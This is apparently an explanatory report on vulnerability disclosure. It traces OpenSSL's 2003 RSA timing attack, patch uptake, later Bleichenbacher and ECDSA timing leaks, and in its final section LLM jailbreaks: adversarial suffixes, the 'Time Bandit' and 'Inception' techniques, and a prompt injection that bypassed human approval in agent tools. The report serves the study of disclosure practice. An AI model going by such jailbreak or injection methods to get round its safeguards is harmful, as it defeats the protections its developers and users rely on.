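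However, having the code did not mean that people used it. Peter Gutmann, who wrote cryptlib, had included blinding for about three years, but disconnected it after finding that "not a single person used it". He wrote this on 17 March in *Brumley & Boneh timing attack on OpenSSL* (2003), and blamed "general ignorance" for people not using OpenSSL's version either. He told CERT/CC that no user had ever asked for blinding. At the time, anyone who wanted it had to edit cryptlib's source code.

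In a message that Eugen Leitl (2003) forwarded to the same list, Gutmann explained why he had left blinding optional. One of his users ran cryptlib on a small embedded processor that took 10 to 15 seconds to set up a connection. At 15 seconds each, the attack's 1.5 million queries would have fully occupied the device for about eight and a half months, which somebody would have noticed. Another user ran it on a mainframe so short of computing time that a hundred or so connection attempts would have set off alarms. Both users already found connection setup too slow, and blinding would have slowed it further.

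That is a reasonable argument for letting those two users turn blinding off. It is a weaker argument for requiring everyone else to turn it on themselves, because a library's author cannot know everywhere the library runs. The lack of requests is also weak evidence that users didn't need protection, since few of them would have known the attack existed.

Netscape told CERT/CC that its cryptographic libraries had used blinding since 1997, the year after Kocher's paper. Programs built on those libraries were already safe from the attack in 2003, so their developers did not have to do anything.

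### Faults in the first patch

Red Hat shipped the patch on 1 April, and within about a week there were reports that it broke some programs. Nalin Dahyabhai (2003), who was responsible for Red Hat's OpenSSL package, discussed one of these reports on a mailing list for vendors, in *openssl blinding and threads?* A user had said that stunnel misbehaved after the update but worked when rebuilt to use separate processes instead of threads. Dahyabhai replied on 9 April that the blinding changes were apparently not safe for threaded programs, and that OpenSSL would probably release a fix the next day, which it did.

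Threads are parts of a program that run at the same time and share memory. OpenSSL stored one pair of blinding numbers with each key and updated the pair between decryptions. The patch included a lock to stop two threads from creating the first pair at once, but it did not lock the pair during later use. One thread could therefore update the numbers while another was halfway through a decryption. The thread doing the decryption would then remove a different random factor from the one it had put in and get the wrong answer. In the April releases, the thread that created the pair keeps it, and any other thread computes its own numbers for each operation.

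The reported problems left administrators with a difficult choice for a few days. Stunnel's website warned that its copy of Laurie's patch "may or may not be thread safe" and might cause unexplained errors. People who waited for version 0.9.7b got the thread repair, but Hatch reported that this version had a memory leak. He offered stunnel users who could not upgrade his own patch, which he also had to correct, on 23 April.

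These faults came from turning on code that hardly anyone had been using. The mathematics of blinding had been known for seven years, but few people had tried OpenSSL's implementation in busy threaded programs. The public evidence does not show whether the OpenSSL team tested the patch with any of the affected vendors before releasing it. Testing it earlier with a few of them might have caught the thread problem.

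### What the vendors answered

CERT/CC's status labels are only a rough guide to who was at risk. Of the 56 vendors it lists as unknown, 54 sent it no statement, including Cisco, Intel and Nokia. Of the other two, Avaya said it was still investigating, and the developer of PuTTY, a free program for remote logins, sent a long analysis but could not rule the attack out. He thought PuTTY was probably safe because he had "never got round to" adding the speed optimisations that the attack exploited.

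A vendor could be responding to the attack without sending CERT/CC a statement. CERT/CC lists the status of Apache-SSL, another way of adding SSL to Apache, as unknown and has no statement from it. Yet Ben Laurie, who posted OpenSSL's patch, had his personal page on Apache-SSL's website. Of the 37 affected vendors, 19 sent no statement, but for 18 of those CERT/CC pointed readers to an announcement or advisory published elsewhere.

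A single status could also cover a whole company. CERT/CC lists IBM as affected, although IBM's AIX operating system was safe and only an optional set of Linux tools for it included the vulnerable software. VanDyke Software is listed as affected because of one program, which was vulnerable only when it used an old version of its login protocol.

Some of the labels are hard to reconcile. CERT/CC counted RSA Security as not affected and OpenSSL as affected, though the two were in much the same position. RSA Security said that developers using its Crypto-C library had to enable blinding explicitly, and that another of its products left blinding off by default. Brumley told Bugtraq that Crypto++ was "not vulnerable in practice" because of the way it did its arithmetic, but its developers said that version 5.0 and earlier might be vulnerable to similar attacks, and added blinding in version 5.1.

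## After the patch: unpatched servers and returning attacks

Security researchers use "long tail" for the systems that stay vulnerable long after a fix is available, and the phrase covers several problems. Some administrators never install the patch, and some products never adopt the defence, which leaves their users with nothing to install. A fully patched system can also become vulnerable again when researchers find a new leak of the same kind, as happened to OpenSSL's users within days of the blinding patch.

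### An unmeasured tail, and three measured ones

Nobody seems to have published a count of the servers that stayed open to the timing attack after March 2003. *When Private Keys are Public* (Yilek, Rescorla and colleagues, 2009) reviewed earlier studies of how quickly people repair their servers and mentioned none on this flaw.

Counting the unpatched servers would have been difficult. Red Hat and other distributors put repairs into older versions of OpenSSL, so a server's version number did not show whether it used blinding. Blinding also doesn't change the messages a server sends, so a surveyor would have had to time each server from nearby. Brumley and Boneh's method took 5,600 queries to read a single bit.

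Researchers did measure the response to three other OpenSSL flaws that were easier to test for. In *Security holes... Who cares?*, Rescorla (2003) followed servers after OpenSSL announced a flaw in July 2002 that let an attacker take over a web server. Yilek and colleagues studied a fault that had made the copy of OpenSSL shipped with Debian, a version of Linux, produce guessable keys. In *The Matter of Heartbleed*, Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues tracked the 2014 repair of Heartbleed, a flaw that let anyone read parts of a server's memory.

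| Flaw | Sample | Early measurement | Late measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server takeover, 2002 (Rescorla) | 891 web servers that advertised OpenSSL | More than two thirds vulnerable after two weeks | About 60% vulnerable after 27 days |
| Debian weak keys, 2008 (Yilek and colleagues) | 751 servers with weak keys, out of about 59,000 contacted | First survey four days after the announcement | About 30% of the 751 still vulnerable after almost six months |
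| Heartbleed, 2014 (Durumeric and colleagues) | Encrypted sites among the million most popular | 11.5% vulnerable after two days | 3.1% vulnerable after two months |

The Heartbleed percentages look much better partly because they are shares of all encrypted sites, including those that never had the flaw. Durumeric and colleagues estimated that between 24% and 55% of encrypted sites were vulnerable at the start. On that estimate, between 6% and 13% of those vulnerable sites were still unpatched two months later.

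### What made people install a repair

Rescorla built his sample by searching Google for random dictionary words together with "https". He then sent each server a message one byte too long, which a repaired server rejected and an unrepaired one accepted without harm. The percentage still vulnerable after $t$ days fitted this curve:

$$V(t) = 36e^{-0.11t} + 60.$$

The first term halves about every six days. The 60 is constant and represents administrators who apparently were not going to act on the announcement.

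Many of them did act after 13 September, when news came out that a worm called Slapper was breaking into servers through the flaw. This second wave of repairs took several weeks, followed much the same curve as the first, and levelled off with about a third of the servers still vulnerable. Rescorla concluded that administrators fell into three roughly equal groups: those who respond to an announcement, those who wait for an actual attack, and those who do nothing. He thought waiting could be reasonable, since early patches are sometimes faulty.

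Repair rates also varied with who ran the server. After 27 days, 71% of the servers in groups of four or fewer were still vulnerable, compared with 15% at Verio, the largest hosting company in the sample. Another hosting company, Alabanza, repaired all its servers, but only after the worm appeared.

Administrators could also have closed the hole by changing one setting to turn off an obsolete version of SSL that hardly any browser still needed. They seem to have done this on at most ten servers. More than 90% of the vendors' advisories didn't mention that only servers accepting the old version were at risk, so most administrators probably didn't know they had this option.

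Few people installed the second fix. The first fixed release in 2002 contained a fault that let attackers crash a server, and OpenSSL replaced it ten days after the original announcement. At day 27, fewer than 5% of the servers ran the corrected version. The thread fault of 2003 was also fixed in a second release, so that fix may have reached few servers too.

The Debian repair went more slowly, and for a different reason: installing the patch did not replace weak keys that servers already had. From September 2006 to May 2008, Debian's version of OpenSSL generated keys with so little randomness that only 294,912 keys of each size were possible. Yilek and colleagues generated them all and checked which servers used one. The owner of an affected server had to make a new key and usually obtain a new certificate, the document that ties a key to a website.

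Replacements continued for the whole six months, rather than coming in a quick burst and then almost stopping. Some were ordinary renewals of expiring certificates. Even those did not always help, because in 24 cases a certificate authority (a company that issues certificates) issued a new certificate for the same weak key. *Random number generation done wrong* (Heninger, 2017) cites a count from 2013, five years after the announcement, that found Debian's weak keys on 31,111 remote-login servers.

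If someone had used the timing attack to steal a server's key before March 2003, the key would have stayed compromised after the server switched on blinding. Heartbleed is the best indication of how many owners replace a key that an attacker might have. Of the popular sites still vulnerable two days after the announcement, 73% installed the patch within a month but only 10% replaced their certificates, and 14% of those reused the old key in the new certificate. *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed* (2014) reports that over 73% of vulnerable certificates had not been reissued after three weeks.

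Heartbleed's patching was otherwise the fastest of the three, despite an untidy disclosure. A Google employee found the flaw on 21 March 2014, and Google repaired its own servers that day. CloudFlare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, was told on 31 March, a day before OpenSSL. Codenomicon, a Finnish company, then found the flaw independently, and OpenSSL disclosed it on 7 April after learning that two groups had found it. Red Hat and Debian had less than a day's warning, and Ubuntu, Cisco and Juniper had none. Durumeric and colleagues believe this delayed some repairs. The first scans by possible attackers came within 22 hours, but the flaw was famous, and all but five of the hundred most popular sites had patched by about that time.

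Patching of Heartbleed almost stopped after two weeks. Durumeric and colleagues then sent the operators of the remaining machines a list of the vulnerable addresses. They wrote to a random half of the contacts on 28 April and to the rest on 7 May. After eight days, 39.5% of the first group had started patching, a rate 47% higher than the 26.8% in the group not yet contacted. All 17 operators who answered a follow-up survey had already heard of Heartbleed. Most often, they explained that their own scans had missed the vulnerable machines or that they did not control those machines. For these operators, at least, the list of addresses was probably the useful part of the message.

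That kind of list would have been very hard to make in 2003, for the same reasons that a survey was hard. A worm was also unlikely, since stealing one key took about two hours from a nearby machine. If administrators behaved as they had eight months earlier, more than half of the affected servers were still vulnerable a month after the patch, and there was little to prompt the remaining administrators to install it. The timing flaw was also less alarming than one that let an attacker take over a server. But anyone who later upgraded OpenSSL for another reason got blinding by default. Many servers probably stayed unpatched at first, and their number probably fell as people replaced old software, though no one has the data to show it.

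### Products that never get the repair

Many vulnerable machines have no administrator looking after them. Durumeric and colleagues identified 74 kinds of device and software package with the Heartbleed flaw, including printers, firewalls, security cameras and a till system for pizza shops. Such devices made up 56% of the 588,686 vulnerable machines in their scan of 24 April 2014. The researchers left them out of the notification experiment because their owners probably had no way to patch them.

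Less visible machines can stay unpatched for longer. CERT.at's *Heartbleed in Österreich* (2014) counted 1,850 vulnerable web servers under Austria's .at domain on 19 April and 740 at the end of July. Over the same period, the number of vulnerable mail servers fell more slowly, from 1,000 to 520.

There is no similar count of products that never adopted blinding. CERT/CC's vendor list for the timing attack can't stand in for one because it marks many vendors as "unknown". The list for the next SSL flaw, a month later, has the same gap (CERT/CC, 2003), and Cisco and Intel are "unknown" on both. Some of the vendors that didn't report their status may have shipped unblinded RSA for years.

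### Attacks on what the server does with the answer

Blinding protects the calculation that uses the private key, but not what the server does with the result. Three Czech researchers, Vlastimil Klíma, Ondřej Pokorný and Tomáš Rosa, published an attack on that step in the same month as the timing attack. OpenSSL issued an advisory and a patch on 19 March, two days after the patch for blinding.

Their attack extended one that Daniel Bleichenbacher had published in 1998. Before a browser encrypts its secret, it pads the secret to a fixed format, and some servers sent a distinctive error when a decrypted message lacked that format. Suppose an attacker has recorded someone's encrypted secret $c = m^e \bmod N$. The attacker picks a number $s$ and sends the server $c \cdot s^e \bmod N$, which decrypts to $ms \bmod N$. This is the same property of RSA that makes blinding work. If the server does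 not complain about the format, the attacker learns that

$$2B \le ms \bmod N < 3B,$$

where $B$ is a known number that depends only on the size of the key. Each such answer rules out some values of $m$, and after enough of them only one is left. Blinding makes no difference, because the server removes the random factor before it checks the format.

The accepted defence was for the server to hide the error by replacing a badly formatted secret with a random one and carrying on, so that the connection failed later in the ordinary way. But SSL also places a version number inside the secret. CERT/CC's *SSL/TLS implementations disclose side channel information via PKCS #1 v1.5 version number* (2003) explains that some servers checked this number only when the format was correct, and sent an error at once if the number was wrong. That error revealed that the format was correct, which the defence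 was meant to hide. In a laboratory, the attack typically took about 55 hours and 13 million guesses. It let the attacker decrypt one recorded session or forge a signature, but not recover the key. The fix was to handle a secret with a wrong version number like any other bad secret.

In this case, CERT/CC mostly recorded repairs that vendors had already made. It notified most vendors on 18 April, more than a week after Apple and OpenSSL had released fixed versions. It notified GnuTLS of both this problem and the timing attack on 15 April. Mirapoint, a maker of e-mail systems, told CERT/CC that it had fixed the problem on 21 February. OpenSSL had released its fix for that winter's other timing leak two days earlier, so Mirapoint may have confused the two problems.

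The leak patched in February 2003 also came back. It affected the encryption of traffic after the two sides have agreed on keys. TLS commonly added a checksum to each message, padded the result to a whole number of blocks and then encrypted it. OpenSSL had skipped the checksum when the padding was wrong, and the time saved revealed the error. The patch made OpenSSL compute the checksum regardless. However, the time this takes depends slightly on the message's length, and a server cannot determine the right length when the padding is wrong. The 2008 TLS standard described this remaining timing difference as too small to exploit.

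In 2013, Nadhem AlFardan and Kenny Paterson of Royal Holloway, University of London, exploited it in an attack called Lucky Thirteen, which could recover pieces of encrypted traffic such as login cookies. They told vendors before publishing, and OpenSSL released a fix the day after the announcement. The fix was faulty, and OpenSSL corrected it six days later. In 2016, Juraj Somorovsky found that the rewritten padding check had introduced a worse flaw on processors with built-in encryption instructions. The code no longer checked that a message was long enough to contain both the padding and the checksum.

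Bleichenbacher's attack still worked in 2017. Hanno Böck, Somorovsky and Craig Young called their version ROBOT, short for "Return Of Bleichenbacher's Oracle Threat", and found almost a third of the hundred most popular websites vulnerable, including Facebook and PayPal. They demonstrated the attack by signing a message with Facebook's key. The flaws were in TLS code that vendors including F5, Citrix and Cisco had written or modified themselves, not in OpenSSL. Their servers revealed whether a message's padding was valid through different error messages, dropped connections or timeouts. The researchers contacted the vendors before publishing in December, and most produced patches. Cisco declined to fix one line of devices that it had stopped selling years before, though the researchers found many still in use. Those devices could exchange keys only with RSA, so their owners could not simply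 disable it.

In 2023 the Marvin attack, by Kario of Red Hat, showed that OpenSSL was vulnerable again, this time through timing. OpenSSL had long hidden the error message, but the time it took to remove the blinding factor after decryption varied slightly with the result. This revealed enough about the decrypted number for a Bleichenbacher attack. Rivest had wanted the blinding steps to take a fixed time when he proposed the defence in 1995. He was right to worry about them, although the leak exposed the message rather than the key. Kario first reported a possible leak in July 2020 and identified the specific one two years later. OpenSSL published its repair in February 2023. A finder who can show only that something is leaking may need years to show where, which is hard to fit into a 45-day schedule.

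### Timing leaks in signatures

A server also uses a private key to sign messages, which proves its identity. Brumley and Tuveri (2011), in *Remote Timing Attacks are Still Practical*, stole a key from an OpenSSL server by timing its signatures. (This is Billy Bob Brumley, not the David Brumley of the 2003 paper.) The server used ECDSA, a signature method that doesn't involve RSA, so RSA blinding couldn't protect the key.

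For each ECDSA signature, the server picks a fresh secret number $k$. The signature consists of two public numbers, $r$ and $s$, with

$$s = \frac{h + dr}{k} \bmod n,$$

where $h$ is computed from the message, $d$ is the private key and $n$ is a public constant. Anyone who learns $k$ for a single signature can solve for $d$. Knowing merely that $k$ is unusually small also helps, if the attacker has enough such signatures.

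OpenSSL leaked that information for one family of the curves used in ECDSA. Its procedure was considered resistant to timing attacks because it performs the same operations for every binary digit of $k$. But to save time, the code skipped the zeros at the front, so it signed faster when $k$ was smaller.

Brumley and Tuveri collected 8,192 signatures and kept the 64 fastest. On the curve they attacked, about one $k$ in 64 starts with at least seven zeros, so about 128 of the signatures should have qualified, and with perfect timing measurements the 64 fastest would all have been among them. The calculation needed 43 qualifying signatures. When a single switch connected the attacking computer to the server, about nine of the 64 did not qualify on average, and a random choice of 43 then avoids all of those only about once in 94,000 tries. However, the calculation sometimes still worked with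 a wrong one included. It could take hours, but it required no further contact with the server, and collecting even 16,384 signatures had taken only a few minutes.

Their attack was harder than Brumley and Boneh's in one respect, because $k$ changes with every signature and they could not repeat a measurement to average out the noise. They tested it on the same machine and across one switch, a shorter distance than the half mile of 2003. Their repair adds $n$ to $k$ once or twice, so that the sum always has the same number of digits. The signature stays valid, and the patch is a few lines long.

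The public knew about this flaw before there was an official fix. On 18 May 2011, JVN (2011), a Japanese database of software flaws, reported that no fix existed and advised people to stop using ECDSA. OpenSSL had told CERT/CC that the affected code was "very rarely used". On the oss-sec mailing list, a contributor asked OpenSSL's developers whether distributors could safely ship the patch printed in the paper. OpenSSL added a fix based on that patch, but Red Hat's bug report mentions concerns that the new code had a condition the wrong way round. The finders in 2011 had to supply the repair along with the attack, whereas the developers in 2003 had a tested idea and seven years of literature to draw on.

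OpenSSL later repeated its 2003 mistake more directly. In *Constant-Time Callees with Variable-Time Callers*, Pereida García and Brumley (2016) recovered ECDSA keys from a version of OpenSSL that already contained safe code for the operations involved. One part of OpenSSL did not use that code, just as most programs had not used blinding before 2003.

Thillard, Rondepierre and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Timing and SEMA on Embedded OpenSSL's ECDSA*, counted ten CVE entries that mention timing attacks on OpenSSL between 2003 and 2018. The later record is harder to compare because in May 2019 OpenSSL stopped promising to defend against attacks from the same physical machine. Taken literally, that change would exclude the first of Brumley and Boneh's experiments, but not the ones over a network. A flaw that a vendor declares out of scope may stay unpatched indefinitely, and a count of CVE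 entries will miss it.

Another signing leak came to light in January 2025. *CVE-2024-13176*, the security company Rapid7's copy of OpenSSL's advisory, describes a timing difference of around 300 nanoseconds when the top word of a secret number is zero. This mainly affects the P-521 curve. On a 64-bit computer, its 521-bit numbers fill eight words and put the remaining nine bits in a ninth, which is zero in about one of every 512 signatures. OpenSSL rated the flaw low severity because an attacker would need to be on the same machine or a very fast connection. Brumley and Boneh had needed a difference of about 2.5 microseconds for each number they sent, roughly eight times as much. At the 2025 OpenSSL Conference, Billy Brumley still presented the library's arithmetic as a source of leaks and marked three places in the ECDSA formula where one could occur.

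### What TLS 1.3 removed

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, published TLS 1.3 in 2018. It left out RSA key exchange, in which the browser encrypts a secret for the server to decrypt. Instead, both sides contribute fresh random values to a Diffie-Hellman exchange, and the server uses its private key only to sign. TLS 1.3 also dropped the checksum-then-pad encryption that Lucky Thirteen attacked.

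A server that accepts only TLS 1.3 is safe from the 2003 attack and the whole family of Bleichenbacher attacks, because an attacker can no longer submit a number for it to decrypt. This is a more thorough fix than blinding or hiding errors, which leave the dangerous decryption step in place and depend on every programmer handling it correctly. TLS 1.3 also limits the damage from a stolen key. The thief can pose as the server but can't decrypt conversations recorded earlier, because their keys came from random values that both sides have thrown away.

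The timing problem moved to signing, where it had already appeared in 2011 and appeared again in 2016 and 2025. An attacker controls less of the input to signing than to RSA decryption, because the server chooses part of what it signs. But ECDSA is very sensitive to small leaks about the secret nonce $k$.

Most servers also kept supporting older versions for older browsers. That can endanger TLS 1.3 connections too. If a server uses the same RSA key for both versions, an attacker may be able to use a Bleichenbacher flaw in the old one to forge a signature for the new one. Tibor Jager, Jörg Schwenk and Somorovsky warned of this in 2015, while TLS 1.3 was still a draft. CERT/CC had mentioned the risk of forged signatures in its April 2003 note, and recommended using different keys for different servers and applications.

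Old protocols disappear slowly. Browsers that supported the successor to SSL version 2 had been available since 1996, and by 2002 clients limited to version 2 were extremely rare. Yet Yilek and colleagues cite a survey of 19,429 servers in 2005 and 2006 in which more than 80% still accepted version 2.

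## Jailbreaks reported as flaws shared by many chatbots

By 2023, researchers studying chatbots faced a problem much like Brumley and Boneh's. The same attack worked on products from several companies, and each company needed to hear about it.

### The 2023 disclosure

In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used software to generate text that, when added to a forbidden request, made a chatbot more likely to answer it. They developed the attack using open-weight models and had not planned to attack commercial ones. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, Zifan Wang decided to try it on ChatGPT while the group was discussing its results, and the researchers were surprised that it worked.

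The jailbreak worked much better on some models than on others. Mashable, in *Researchers jailbreak AI chatbots* (2023), reported success rates of 99% for Vicuna, an open-weight model based partly on Meta's Llama, 84% for ChatGPT and 2.1% for Anthropic's Claude. A shared jailbreak can therefore be far more urgent for one vendor than for another, and the two may want very different amounts of time before publication.

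The researchers told Meta, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI before they published, according to *AI Safety Newsletter #17* from the Center for AI Safety, which was involved in the research. The paper is dated Thursday 27 July, and Mashable, citing The New York Times (2023), reported that the companies had heard earlier that week, so they probably had a few days' notice at most. Most vendors had even less notice of the SSL timing attack in 2003, but OpenSSL had a month.

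The New York Times reported that the researchers published some of the strings they had generated and withheld others to limit misuse. This limited disclosure probably gave less protection than withholding attack code usually does, because the paper also explained how to generate more strings. Popular Science's *Researchers found a command that could ‘jailbreak’ chatbots like Bard and GPT* reports that the researchers described the number of possible attacks as "virtually unlimited".

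It is hard to tell what the companies did in the few days they had. The Center for AI Safety wrote that the companies had taken "preliminary measures" but did not describe any. Mashable could not confirm the results in its own tests on ChatGPT. OpenAI may already have blocked the published strings, but a few failed attempts are weak evidence of this when a jailbreak works only some of the time.

Zou and colleagues wrote on their website that they expected some of the exact strings to stop working. They doubted that vendors could ever fully fix the underlying behaviour, because similar attacks on image-recognition systems had gone unsolved for ten years. The largest difference from 2003, when a known defence was ready to switch on, is that nobody in 2023 had a robust defence to recommend. More notice would therefore have given the companies time to block known strings but not to solve the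 problem.

### CERT/CC and "Time Bandit"

CERT/CC handled a jailbreak of a single product before it handled the shared ones. Dave Kuszmar had found a jailbreak, known as Time Bandit, that got past ChatGPT-4o's safeguards by confusing the model about the historical period under discussion. CERT/CC notified OpenAI on 16 December 2024 and published its note, VU#733789, on 30 January 2025, after the 45 days it generally allows.

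CERT/CC reproduced the jailbreak several times in its own tests. ChatGPT removed CERT/CC's prompt and displayed a message saying the prompt violated the usage policies, but then answered it anyway. One safeguard had evidently flagged the request without stopping the reply.

In the note, CERT/CC wrote that OpenAI "has mitigated this vulnerability", but did not describe the change or report repeating its test afterwards. It quoted an OpenAI spokesperson, who thanked the finder and said that the company was constantly working to make its models safer. Further down the same page, CERT/CC lists OpenAI's status as "Unknown" and says that it has received no statement from the company. Perhaps the spokesperson's words reached CERT/CC outside the system vendors use to enter their replies. A reader who looked only at the vendor entry would not learn that OpenAI had responded.

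CERT/CC last revised the machine-readable version of the note in July 2026, a year and a half after publication, but still lists no affected product in it.

### Two jailbreaks and eight services

On 6 March 2025, five weeks after publishing the Time Bandit note, CERT/CC began telling companies about two more jailbreaks. Kuszmar had found one, which he called Inception, and Jacob Liddle had found the other. Inception relies on an imagined scenario and Time Bandit on a pretended historical setting, so they may belong to the same class of jailbreak. If they do, whatever OpenAI changed in January did not fix the whole class.

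CERT/CC published its note, VU#667211, on 25 April. The note listed eight services as vulnerable to Inception: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral AI. It listed all of them except Meta AI as vulnerable to Liddle's jailbreak.

| Vendor | Date CERT/CC notified it | Days before publication | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI | 6 March 2025 | 50 | Unknown |
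| DeepSeek | 6 March 2025 | 50 | Not affected by Inception; unknown for Liddle's jailbreak |
| Meta | 18 March 2025 | 38 | Unknown |
| X, for Grok | 8 April 2025 | 17 | Unknown |
| Microsoft, for Copilot | No entry | – | No entry |

Every vendor with a listed notification date had more than two weeks' notice, a clear improvement on the day or two that 96 vendors had in 2003. But five companies knew about the jailbreaks 33 days before X did. CERT/CC does not explain this delay or why Microsoft has no entry. Microsoft may have heard from OpenAI, since Copilot relied heavily on OpenAI's models, but that is a guess.

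CERT/CC covered the remedy in one sentence, writing that various affected vendors had provided statements and altered their services to prevent the jailbreak. It did not say which vendors, and the only statement it printed is DeepSeek's, dated 27 March. In that statement, DeepSeek reported no changes to its service, promised to keep improving its model's protection, and classed the problem as a jailbreak, not a vulnerability in the system's architecture.

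That distinction probably explains why DeepSeek's entry for Inception reads "Not Affected", although CERT/CC named DeepSeek among the affected services. The label can mislead people. The Hacker News's report on the note named the seven other services but not DeepSeek.

The problem is worse in the machine-readable version of the note, which security software can use to flag what needs attention. CERT/CC records a status there for only one vendor, DeepSeek, which it lists as "not affected". The other six vendors have no status because the format has no code for "unknown", as CERT/CC warns in the file. Software that relied on this file would find two jailbreaks and no affected products.

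CERT/CC rated each jailbreak as low in severity on its own, but thought the risk was greater because the same words worked on so many services. It also worried that an attacker could use a legitimate service as cover, since traffic to a well-known chatbot attracts little suspicion.

### The 2003 and 2025 notes compared

CERT/CC used much the same template for the jailbreaks as for the timing attack, with sections for a description, an impact, a solution and a list of vendors, but the amount it could fill in differed.

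| Field | Timing attack, 2003 | Time Bandit, January 2025 | Two shared jailbreaks, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected version | OpenSSL up to 0.9.6i and 0.9.7a, plus versions of other products | "ChatGPT-4o" | Names of services only |
| Fixed version | OpenSSL 0.9.6j and 0.9.7b, plus versions of other products | None | None |
| Way to check the repair | Look up the version number, or repeat the published attack | None | None |
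| Action for users | Install the update and watch for signs of attack | None | None |
| Vendors marked as affected | 37 of 116 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 7 |
| CVE number | CVE-2003-0147 | None | None |
| Revisions | 67, the last in August 2004 | 5, the last in July 2026 | 3, the last in April 2025 |

The 2003 entries were often specific. IBM, for example, told customers that OpenSSL package 0.9.6g-3 would replace the vulnerable 0.9.6g-2. CERT/CC kept adding to its note on the timing attack for 17 months as vendors reported their progress, but it stopped revising the April 2025 note after four days. It rated the timing attack's severity at 9.42, a low score on its scale of 0 to 180. The numerical severity fields for the shared jailbreaks are blank.

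In the 2003 draft that hack4life leaked, CERT/CC included advice for people who could not install a patch yet. It suggested longer RSA keys and told administrators to check their logs for unusually large numbers of failed connections. It also suggested that sensitive sites require visitors to identify themselves with certificates, but acknowledged that this would only narrow down who could be responsible for an attack, not prevent one.

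Some of the gaps in the 2025 reports make sense. A person using ChatGPT in a browser has no patch to install. A hosted model's name also doesn't reliably identify a version. OpenAI could change GPT-4o, or the filters around it, without changing the name, so "ChatGPT-4o" describes the product both before and after the mitigation.

But other people did need information they could act on. A company whose help desk runs on one of these models would want to know whether its supplier had changed the model itself or only the supplier's own chatbot. DeepSeek, Meta and Mistral AI also release open-weight models, and people running their own copies would have to protect those copies themselves. CERT/CC could have advised both groups to check their logs or add their own filters, much as it had advised administrators in 2003.

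A record of a flaw in AI software can include all the details missing from the jailbreak notes. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* lists a flaw in a set of Amazon tools for building AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with a model's help. A hostile prompt could bypass the step at which a human approves an action and run code on the user's machine. The record lists versions before 0.8.5 as affected and version 0.8.5 as fixed, and it includes advice to upgrade. Amazon could provide those details because the faulty part was ordinary software that people install.

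### What CERT/CC's parent institute concluded about AI flaws

Staff at the Software Engineering Institute, CERT/CC's parent organisation, had been thinking about this mismatch for years. In *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems*, Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2021) asked what would change if flaws in machine learning got CVE numbers. They considered each of six stages of handling a flaw, from discovery to response, both for a flaw in a learning algorithm and for a flaw in a particular trained model.

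For shared jailbreaks, it matters whether the flaw is in a trained model or in the learning algorithm. A model's owner can retrain it or put a filter in front of it, but a learning algorithm may have no owner, and a weakness in it could appear in every model trained with it. The "systemic weakness" that CERT/CC described in 2025 seemed closer to a flaw in the algorithm, but CERT/CC's template only had room for a list of companies.

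Spring and colleagues also used CERT/CC's broad definition of a vulnerability, which includes those caused by design decisions or unexpected interactions between systems as well as by programming errors. A jailbreak fits that definition easily but fits the CVE system less well. They pointed out that CVE numbers go to flaws in particular products or protocols, while categories of flaw have a separate list. A jailbreak that works on eight chatbots has features of both a particular flaw and a category.

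By July 2026, Carnegie Mellon University was warning that a flaw in one model could be quietly repeated in dozens of products built on the same technology. The institute had by then helped build FLARE-AI, a platform for reporting AI flaws. The university also wrote that the AI community had lacked a formal way to report such flaws, alert vendors and coordinate a response. That is a little too strong, since CERT/CC had accepted reports of three jailbreaks and passed them on to as many as seven companies. The reports reached vendors, but CERT/CC had much less success getting answers it could publish.

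### Whether a jailbreak should get a CVE number

None of the three jailbreaks has a CVE number, and people disagree about whether they should have one. Zafran argues that coordination suffers without shared identifiers, because it is harder to write detection rules, design defences and set repair deadlines when each researcher describes an attack differently.

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues against giving CVE numbers to AI models. Before giving a model a number, NVIDIA would ask whether the model failed at its intended function in a way that breached security, and whether the problem is specific to that model, so that a number would help users find and fix it. NVIDIA thinks the answer to both questions is almost always no. In its view, a jailbroken model is still turning inputs into outputs as it was trained to do, and every model is open to attacks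 of this kind. It allows one possible exception, for a model deliberately sabotaged through its training data, because people can track the specific file that contains the sabotage.

The first of these answers is hard to accept when a developer has trained a model to refuse dangerous requests, because refusing is then part of the model's purpose and a jailbreak makes it fail at that. The claim that all models are susceptible is true, but it leaves out large differences between them. The 2023 attack usually worked on ChatGPT and rarely on Claude, which a customer choosing between them might want to know.

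NVIDIA's point about usefulness is stronger, because a CVE number does little for a customer who has no version to check and nothing to install. But its argument doesn't rule out a number for ChatGPT. NVIDIA blames the application around a model for failing to detect hostile requests, and says any CVE number should go to the application. ChatGPT is such an application, and OpenAI runs both it and the model inside it.

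The CVE Program has not settled which AI flaws count as vulnerabilities. At a workshop in spring 2024, members of its board sorted through examples of AI flaws and found no reason why they could not assign numbers to vulnerabilities in large language models, according to the program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2024). In October, Art Manion, who had written CERT/CC's note on the timing attack in 2003, helped to present new rules that applied to any technology, including cloud services and AI, according to the CVE Program's notes of the event (2024).

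It was harder to agree on particular cases. The programme's working group on AI asked its members which examples they would give a CVE number, and the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2025) for 22 January describe the results as "surprisingly mixed". CERT/CC published the Time Bandit note eight days later. By October 2025 the group had drafted a playbook saying that most problems arise in applications and not in the models themselves, a position close to NVIDIA's. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) show that the board was still discussing how to distinguish a vulnerability from a weakness or an exploit.

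A board member warned in December 2024 that if the programme did not decide the scope of AI entries, other organisations might. One vendor, OpenAI, decided for itself in its November 2025 policy, which excludes jailbreaks.

Some other attacks on AI systems do get CVE numbers. *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (2025) sorted about 128,000 entries from 2021 to 2025 and classed about 0.52% of them, or roughly 670, as attacks that exploit the behaviour of an AI system. Another 1.05% were conventional flaws in the software used to build or run AI. The figures are approximate because an AI system did the sorting. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* proposes keeping the CVE system for security vulnerabilities and setting up a separate process, with its own rules, for AI flaws.

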